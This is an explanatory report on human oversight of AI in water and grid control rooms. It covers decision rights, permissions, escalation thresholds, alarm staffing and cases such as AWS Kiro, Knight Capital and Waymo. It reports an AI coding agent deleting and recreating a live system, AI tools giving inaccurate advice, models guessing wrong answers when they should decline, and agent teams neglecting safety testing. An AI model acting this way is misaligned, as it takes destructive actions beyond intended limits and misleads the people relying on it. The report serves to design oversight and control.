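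Grid operators can contain a failure by shedding load, or cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* concluded that shedding enough load in time would have kept the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio. A failed alarm system and poor training had left staff without a clear understanding of the grid's condition. The main organisations also disagreed about whether there was an emergency and who could do what in one. The task force worried that even operators who understood the situation might hesitate to black out a city if they could face lawsuits or retaliation. It recommended that legislators and regulators protect anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines.

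NERC's post-blackout standard on operating staff called for written procedures that let operators act in real time, including shedding load, "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". Their legal protection was less consistent. By 2006 some US state regulators had said informally that operators had adequate protection, and the federal regulator was willing to consider limits on liability case by case. The task force still warned that retaliation could be a powerful disincentive.

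The newer standard TOP-001-6, NERC's *Transmission Operations*, requires transmission companies to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, but its requirements don't repeat the older wording about higher-level approval. It also forbids them to exceed certain critical limits for longer than a set time, which leaves little time to consult a manager. A power company that wants operators to be certain of their authority should therefore keep the older wording in its own procedures.

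TOP-001-6 gives control-room staff the explicit right to approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. A water company could extend this right to AI updates, so that an update due during a burst waits until the control-room operator agrees. TOP-001-6 also requires companies to work to the stricter limit when two operating limits differ. This would be a sensible default when an engineer and an AI disagree about how low a reservoir can safely go.

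Whoever is free to act can also be held liable for failing to act. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe how American Electric Power failed to shed enough load in time when ERCOT ordered it to during a winter emergency in February 2011. The settlement imposed a total penalty of $225,000 for ten violations, including this one. The penalty fell on the company, which had to ensure its staff could carry out the order.

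The orders show how to divide a decision according to what each party knows. MRO, a regional reliability organisation, explains that the coordinator or balancing authority calculates how many megawatts each company must cut, because it can see the whole area. Each transmission operator then carries out the cut according to its own plans and equipment.

Other hazardous industries have similar emergency rules. *Authority To Operate Equipment*, a US Department of Energy text on running its facilities, lets operators take immediate safety actions in an emergency without prior approval, but requires them to tell their supervisors promptly. The invented company adopts this rule for its AI, so any control-room operator can stop the AI at any site and report it afterwards. The company doesn't discipline operators who followed the written guidelines, even if the AI turns out to have been right.

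### Software permissions as decision rights

A decision chart is accurate only if the software enforces it. Suppose the invented company's chart lets six planners confirm maintenance bookings, but 19 accounts in the booking system have permission to do so. The other 13 accounts also carry that decision right, and some of them may belong to software.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, illustrates the problem. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions.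 The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, and quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects much of this. It attributes the December disruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

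The two accounts agree about the permissions, and permissions largely determine how autonomous an agent is. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users configure which actions it can take. An engineer who can change these settings can therefore decide whether a person reviews the agent's actions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but neither account establishes whether a person would have. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI judgement, though it is much better evidence about access control.

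Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to the live systems that customers use. Peer review would work poorly in an emergency because the control-room operator may be the only person available. The invented company therefore requires two people to widen the AI's permissions but only one to reduce them or stop the AI.

Incentives may also matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. There is no public evidence that this target contributed to the outage. But such a target rewards people for using an agent and gives them no reason to restrict it. Jensen and Meckling's control system should address this sort of conflict.

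An AI can still influence decisions after it loses permission to act. In a statement about separate incidents at its retail business in March 2026, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer held the decision but relied on the tool for the important information.

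Permissions are harder to manage when an agent acts for several people. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confine it to what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three. One danger is the "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority to do something the requester could not. Suppose a trainee planner is allowed to book pumps at one site but uses an agent that can book them at all 120. If the booking system checks only the agent's account, the trainee can book pumps at the other 119 sites too. The system should check the trainee's authority each time the agent sends a booking. This goes further than limiting the agent's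 privileges, which the cyber agencies' guidance on agents also recommends.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk AI between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. For the invented company, the supplier is usually the provider and the company the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The provider may identify some of the necessary measures for the deployer to put in place.

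Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company would struggle to show that its overseer had the necessary authority if that person, however well trained, needed a manager's permission to stop the AI.

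Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year's amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. These duties generally don't apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could delay an upgrade to avoid them, but if nobody could stop its AI, it would still have to explain why to its own regulator.

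The Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the service to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The invented company's burst detector probably qualifies. Its pump scheduler may not, although a bad schedule could leave hydrants without pressure. The company applies the same oversight rules to both because its chart is based on what an action can do rather than its legal category.

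### What supplier contracts should reserve

A contract can quietly transfer decision rights to the supplier. If it lets the supplier update the model remotely at any time, the supplier can change how all 120 sites behave, even though the company's chart gives that decision to the head of network operations. The split between proposing and ratifying works well here. The supplier can propose changes because it knows the model, but the company should approve them because it knows its network.

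The contract should let the company test an update on its own data before installing it, refuse or postpone the update, and return to the previous version. The supplier should give notice of any change that could affect the AI's behaviour, including changes to a model it buys from another firm. The company should also be able to stop the AI at any time without losing its warranty or paying a penalty, because a charge would attach a financial cost to a safety decision.

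After an incident, the company needs records of what input the AI received, what it did and which version was running. The company should own those records or have an unconditional right to copy them, in a form it can read without the supplier's software. The supplier's engineers may need remote access to fix faults, but the company should open that access for each job and close it afterwards. The contract should also cover the supplier's failure or withdrawal, for example by letting the company keep running the last approved version while it arranges a replacement.

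Compensation is a poor substitute for these rights. Suppose the supplier's liability is limited to its annual fee of $300,000, and a bad update causes $3 million of damage. The company bears 90% of the loss and also faces the public's anger. The supplier has less reason to test the update than if it were liable for all the damage. A higher limit would give it more reason to test, but it would probably charge more, and compensation still wouldn't restore a hospital's water in time.

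### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a common result of unclear responsibility. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone similarly protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

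Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, although a control panel light had misled them. The light showed that the system had signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

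A later case complicates the argument. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This looks like a moral crumple zone, because Uber had designed both the system and the job of supervising it. But investigators also found that the driver had been watching a phone, so the driver could have been at fault and still have taken more than a fair share of the blame.

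Experiments also suggest that the effect depends on who made the mistake. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people to judge hypothetical crashes involving cars under shared control. Participants blamed the machine less than the human when both made a mistake, but when only one did, they blamed whichever had made it. This supports Elish's concern in the situation control rooms are most likely to face, where an AI makes an error and a tired person misses it. But a regulator with full records may judge differently from people considering imaginary crashes.

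Some philosophers would design the system so that responsibility can be traced to the right person. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue that meaningful human control requires a designer or user who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be on shift, and at the invented company it would usually be the head who approved the AI's limits.

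There is also a practical objection to shielding operators, which is that they may have less reason to pay attention if they never face consequences. The blackout task force's approach deals with this reasonably well, since it protects people who follow approved guidelines and leaves others answerable. That protection works only if people have enough time and information to follow the guidelines. After an incident, the invented company therefore asks whether the operator had a usable alarm, enough time and the authority to stop the AI. If any was missing, the company examines the role of whoever designed or approved the arrangement.

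### Responsibility among AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost when several AI agents share a task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one test, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but these goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

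Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all AI agents. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. But when agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

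The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

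Several obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, which counts against responsibility charts that name several accountable parties. Requiring coders to escalate concerns to the project manager did not close it either.

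In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This raised the average score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for a lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. The lead appears to have worked by restoring testing and repair, while the specification made the agents more cautious in general. The safer software cost more because it treated more patients.

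Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks, so their results may not apply to a control room. But the results do suggest that any company running several agents could have one of them check the combined plan. The invented company's maintenance agent might draft a booking for a pump that the scheduler is relying on that night, even though each system has done its own task correctly. The checking agent could hold the booking until a person looks at it. That agent should have no power to start or stop a pump, and the head of network operations should still answer for the result.

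## Set the thresholds at which the AI must ask or stop

An escalation threshold is a condition, set in advance, under which the AI must ask a person or stop. The invented water company needs thresholds even for decisions its AI may take alone, because some of them will be unusual enough to deserve a second opinion. Its AI currently refers 4% of decisions to a person. The company has to weigh the burden of asking against the harm a mistake could do to judge whether that share is right.

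### A cost rule for asking

Suppose the AI is about to change a pump schedule. Let p be the chance that the change is wrong, and C the cost if a wrong change goes ahead. Asking costs r, which covers the review and the delay, whether or not the change was wrong. The reviewer catches a wrong change with probability d. The expected costs are:

acting alone: p × C

asking: r + p × (1 − d) × C

Asking is cheaper when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

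p × d × C > r

The AI should therefore ask when p is greater than r ÷ (d × C).

At the invented company, a bad schedule costs $20,000, mostly for water tankers and overtime. A review costs $40, made up of $10 for the reviewer's time and $30 for the extra electricity used while the old schedule keeps running. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold is 40 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or 0.25%. If they catch only 40%, it rises to 0.5%.

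| Chance the change is wrong | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking, if reviewers catch 80% | Cost of asking, if reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $44 | $52 |
| 0.3% | $60 | $52 | $76 |
| 1% | $200 | $80 | $160 |

At a 0.3% chance of error, the AI should ask a good reviewer but not a poor one, because a review costs the company $40 either way and a poor reviewer catches fewer errors. The AI is no safer acting alone when its reviewers are poor, so a company with poor reviewers should improve the information they see or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on them, such as a float switch.

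The rule adapts one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. Chow's machine could reject an input instead of classifying it. If correct answers cost nothing, it should reject an input whenever the chance of error is greater than the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. A lower threshold means fewer errors but more rejections. Chow's rule doesn't account for a reviewer missing the error, so it matches the company's rule when d is 1. With the company's costs, Chow's threshold would be 0.2%.

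### What the rule leaves out

The rule works poorly for catastrophic harm. It treats one loss of $20 million as equivalent to a thousand losses of $20,000, although the larger loss might involve deaths or bankrupt the company. It also sets error thresholds that are too low to test in practice. If an error could cost $50 million, the threshold falls to one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below that takes about three million decisions without an error. Even if all of the company's 3,000 daily decisions counted, the test would take 1,000 days. For actions that could cause catastrophic harm, the company should require a person's decision every time or install equipment that prevents the harm.

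The cost of an error also depends on what is happening at other sites. The $20,000 figure assumes that tankers are available, and the company doesn't have enough for 120 sites.

Reviewers can also reject good changes. If they wrongly reject 2% of good schedules, at a cost of $2,000 each time, the average cost of asking rises by about $40 and the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.5%. The company should include this cost, especially for urgent actions such as closing a burst main, where a wrong rejection could flood homes.

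Finally, the rule counts the burden of each referral separately, although a referral on a busy night also delays those behind it. The burden of asking therefore increases as the reviewers' queue grows.

### Calibration

The company also needs a value for p, and the obvious source is the AI's own confidence. An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. To check this, the company can group past decisions by the chance of error the AI gave and count how many in each group were wrong. If the AI gave 10,000 decisions a 0.1% chance of error, about 10 should have been wrong. If 40 were wrong, the true rate was 0.4%, and the AI should have referred them all to a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

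Besides being calibrated, the AI must be able to tell risky decisions from safe ones. An AI that is wrong once in a thousand decisions would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every decision a 0.1% chance of error, but those estimates wouldn't help it choose which decisions to refer. If the invented company picked its 120 daily referrals at random, they would contain an average of 0.12 errors. Reviewing them would cost $4,800 a day and prevent only $1,920 of damage. If the 120 included all three of the AI's daily errors, the same reviews would prevent $48,000 of damage. Even then, 117 of the referrals would be correct decisions, so a reviewer could easily get used to agreeing.

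Calibration can fail in unfamiliar conditions because the company measured it in familiar ones. CISA and its co-authors warn that models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data, which can happen when a production process changes. For example, a new factory might double the demand on one reservoir. A model trained before the factory opened would interpret the new readings using old patterns, possibly with high confidence. Sharma and Pursiainen describe systems in new conditions that fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. A threshold based on confidence will catch these failures only if the AI's confidence also falls.

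Language models often give a wrong answer when they should decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this as a "hallucination rate". The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

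A model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy on the same test, yet it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A company that chose a model for its knowledge could therefore get one that rarely asks for help.

These figures are a good reason not to rely on a language model's own judgement about when to ask, but they don't provide a value of p for a control room. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what a model remembers without tools or supporting documents, whereas a maintenance agent would normally have access to the company's records. The figures are also of little use for judging small predictive models that schedule pumps. The company can run a similar test on its maintenance agent by including questions that its records can't answer, such as the last service date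 of a pump that doesn't exist.

### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Some thresholds can use facts that the company can check without asking the AI how sure it is. The invented company uses five kinds.

| Trigger | Example | What the AI must do | How the trigger can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit | The AI wants a chlorine dose outside its permitted band | Ask the treatment supervisor | A dose inside the band is still wrong |
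| Disagreeing sensors | Two level sensors in one reservoir differ by more than 20 cm | Stop scheduling that site | Both sensors have the same fault |
| Unfamiliar input | Demand is outside the range for that month in the past three years | Ask the control-room operator | Each reading is normal, but the combination is new |
| Irreversible action | A booking would let a crew dismantle a pump | Ask the maintenance planner | A normally reversible action can't be reversed that day |
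| Rate of change | A reservoir will run out of usable water within 60 minutes | Alert the control-room operator and stop scheduling that site | A slow decline never reaches the threshold |

The AI's confidence can't replace these checks because the AI could reason soundly from a wrong reading. If a faulty sensor shows that a reservoir is full, the AI may be very confident that it can switch the pumps off. Disagreement with a second sensor can reveal the fault, provided that the two don't share a power supply or a maintenance error.

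A rate-of-change trigger can be much better than a fixed level. When the low-level alarm sounds, the reservoir holds 1,200 cubic metres, which would normally last four hours. After a large burst, it might lose 3,000 cubic metres an hour and run out in 24 minutes, barely longer than the 22 minutes a person needs to respond. A trigger that used the rate of loss to calculate the time remaining would sound earlier in a burst, when the reservoir still held 3,000 cubic metres.

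The company's AI makes about 21 decisions every ten minutes, so the company also stops it if it sends the same command to 40 sites in that time. This limit could catch a bad software update that affects every site, but it would also stop the AI when cheap night-time electricity begins and many pumps have good reason to start together. The company can avoid these false alarms by staggering the starts.

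CISA and its co-authors suggest monitoring an AI's output with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags results outside their usual range. The invented company's AI makes an average of 25 decisions a day at each site. If these were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about five, the square root of 25. The company could investigate any site with more than 40 or fewer than 10 decisions in a day, limits that are three times the typical variation from the average. The agencies also recommend a threshold for returning to non-AI systems if the AI's performance falls too low.

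Every trigger will sometimes raise a false alarm. If each of the five did so once a month at each of the 120 sites, the company would have 20 false alarms a day. CISA and its co-authors warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The company should count them separately for each trigger and adjust the triggers that raise the most, but removing a trigger could leave a rare and serious fault undetected.

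Like the operating limits, the triggers should run on equipment that the AI can't change. If the AI checked its own limits, one software fault could disable both the decision and the check. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

When a trigger fires, the alert also needs to explain the situation, because a person can't take over safely without understanding it (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). "Low confidence at site 47" would leave an operator searching for the problem. A better message would be "Site 47: level sensors differ by 80 cm, AI stopped, about 50 minutes of water left".

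### Alerts under an attention budget

"Learning to Run a Power Network" is a series of competitions in which entrants build AI agents to manage a simulated electricity grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition that tested whether agents could warn an operator before failing. That edition attracted 100 participants.

The agents managed part of a standard test grid through 24 week-long scenarios, acting every five minutes. They could reconnect lines, rearrange substations or change how much power each plant produced. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. Any line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could overload others. A scenario ended if the grid could no longer meet all demand.

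Agents could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day. An agent could send three alarms in a row, but over time it could average only one every 16 hours.

An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally at 35 minutes. Later alarms left an operator too little time to study the problem, and earlier ones were too vague. An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100 points on alarms. An agent that failed after a well-timed warning could also score up to 100, with about a third deducted if it named the wrong area. An agent that failed without a valid warning lost 200 points. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up 70%.

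This scoring could have rewarded an agent for causing a blackout after sending an alarm. Marot and colleagues checked the scenarios that the two best agents failed and found no sign of this.

Those two agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four. The winner also sent fewer alarms, at 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. Its budget was below the one unit needed to send an alarm 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

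The winner's advantage seems to have come from planning. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to each overload. In one January scenario, it used its last available alarm more than an hour before the blackout, then took a long series of actions without being able to warn anyone. In two scenarios, both agents happened to run out of alarm budget at about the right time, so their last alarms looked better judged than they probably were.

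Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other agents. The first rule sent an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but only 10 for an agent that tried to fix problems. The rule wasted alarms on overloads the more capable agent could handle. A second version, which also simulated the loss of further lines, gave valid warnings in 21 and 13 scenarios, respectively. A company that improves its AI should therefore retest the alarms, because the remaining failures may be harder to predict.

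The competition is useful evidence about the timing of warnings but weaker evidence about how people respond, because a formula stood in for the operator and nobody took over the grid after an alarm. The researchers concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough, though newer agents may perform differently.

A strict budget would also be dangerous in a real control room, because an AI that had used it up couldn't report an emergency. The invented company instead gives its AI a target for routine referrals and reviews the thresholds if the AI exceeds it. Alarms from the five triggers always go through.

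### Warnings that nobody acts on

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the failure is relevant to any company that relies on automated warnings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

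Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order system and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

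The eighth server then kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault.

Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up when the market opened. But the monitoring tool didn't show the limits for each account, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

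The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Its order doesn't establish whether the people who received the emails had authority to do so, but no warning gave a particular person both the duty and the authority to stop the system. Knight admitted the SEC's jurisdiction but settled without admitting or denying the other findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

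Several triggers could have caught the fault without anyone reading an email. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which would have revealed the mismatch almost immediately. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded the customer orders as complete, so a check for conflicting records could also have caught the fault. Knight's one limit on the orders themselves capped how far their price could move from the market price. It didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have limited how many shares the system bought or sold.

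The invented company therefore sends every trigger to the control-room alarm screen, with the name of the person who must respond and a deadline. That person can stop the AI without asking anyone. If nobody responds to a request in time, the AI stops at that site and conventional controls take over. The company also reviews the automatic emails that its AI and related software already send, turns the important ones into alarms, and switches off the rest.

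## Staff the escalation path for the worst day

The invented company's two reviewers can easily keep up with the usual five referrals an hour. But the company can't staff for the average day, because the events that lead an AI to refer a decision tend to affect many sites at once.

### Why referrals arrive together

Suppose a winter storm cuts the power across half of the company's area. Pumps stop and radio links fail. Paired level sensors begin to disagree because one of each pair has lost power. Customers fill their baths in case the taps run dry, so demand rises above its normal range, and muddy river water pushes the AI towards chlorine doses outside its permitted band. The triggers all work properly, but they fire at dozens of sites within the same hour.

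During the storm, the AI refers 100 decisions an hour instead of the usual five, because it makes twice as many decisions (250 an hour instead of 125) and refers 40% of them instead of 4%. A company that treated referrals as independent would not expect this. If the usual five an hour arrived at random, an hour with 20 or more would occur about once in 330 years.

The problem would barely show in annual statistics. Two six-hour storms a year would add 1,140 referrals to the usual 43,800, an increase of less than 3%. The company therefore needs to look at its busiest hours, including those from before it had an AI, when similar storms filled the alarm screen.

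### The queueing arithmetic

Call centres often estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which uses the number of requests an hour, the number each person can handle an hour and the number of people on duty. On a normal day, the invented company receives 5 referrals an hour and has two reviewers, who can each clear 10 an hour.

The first step is to divide arrivals by one reviewer's capacity, which gives the workload a. For two reviewers, the rest of the calculation is:

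a = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

X = (a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − a ÷ 2) = 0.125 ÷ 0.75 = 0.167

chance of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + X) = 0.167 ÷ 1.667 = 0.1

mean wait = chance of waiting ÷ spare capacity = 0.1 ÷ (20 − 5) = 0.0067 hours, or 24 seconds

Nine referrals in ten reach a reviewer immediately, and the rest wait four minutes on average. The two reviewers are busy only a quarter of the time, so a manager looking for savings might reasonably ask whether the company needs both.

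During the storm, 100 referrals arrive each hour and the reviewers still clear 20, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour. Erlang C no longer applies, because it works only when reviewers can keep up in the long run.

| Time since the storm began | Referrals waiting | Wait for a new referral, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 80 | 4 hours |
| 3 hours | 240 | 12 hours |
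| 6 hours | 480 | 24 hours |

A reservoir lasts four hours after its low-level alarm, so if the alarm prompts a request an hour into the storm, the answer arrives as the water runs out. If the storm ends after six hours and referrals return to normal, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 15 requests an hour and need another 32 hours to clear it.

These figures are probably optimistic, because reviews are likely to take longer in a storm. If each review took nine minutes, the two reviewers would clear only about 13 an hour.

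### How many alarms one person can handle

Engineers in oil, gas and chemicals have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and their standards limit alarm rates. The main documents are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users; and the international standard IEC 62682. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that all three treat an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term.

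Another Chemical Engineering article describes one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, as likely to be acceptable, because the operator can deal with it without neglecting other work. It calls two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day, the "maximum manageable". Emerson, which sells control systems, hosts a table of typical targets under which companies act if the average exceeds 18 alarms an hour.

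The standards treat short bursts of alarms separately. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, based on ISA-18.2 (2016) and EEMUA's guidance. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Emerson's table sets a target of less than 1% of the time in flood. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, an operator may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

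These limits come largely from the experience of the companies on the standards committees, so a company should treat them as a starting point and check them against its own staff. They also suit alarms better than AI referrals. If each referral took six minutes to review, 12 an hour would create 72 minutes of work, and a reviewer would fall behind even with nothing else to do.

The invented company could miss an overload if it relied on the flood threshold. In the storm, each reviewer receives 50 referrals an hour, or about eight every ten minutes, which is below the threshold but five times what a reviewer can clear. The company therefore measures the minutes of work that arrive each hour, including both ordinary alarms and referrals, and plans for no more than 40 minutes per person.

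### How Waymo's cars ask for help

When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis needed help all at once.

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to the company's remote assistance staff. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent becomes available to help another car. Agents don't drive the cars or watch them between requests. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that agents respond in seconds on average and that cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies.

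Waymo can use relatively few agents because each one serves the whole fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Those figures date from 17 February 2026, two months after the outage, and the fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put it at 4,488 cars in late November.

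Sharing agents works well when cars in different places need help at different times. The blackout caused many cars in one city to need help at once. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first request an agent's confirmation that it can proceed, and it waits until someone answers.

### What happened on 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission give most of the timeline. Waymo (2026) describes its fleet, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) covers the effects on the city's emergency services and public transport.

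| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Traffic signals begin to fail; Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty at first |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
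| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. Waymo said the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others retrieved the remaining cars manually. SFMTA calculated from this that as many as 64 stops needed manual retrieval.

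The number of stops is only a rough measure of the harm. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. But a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has not published how long the cars blocked traffic.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stranded Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

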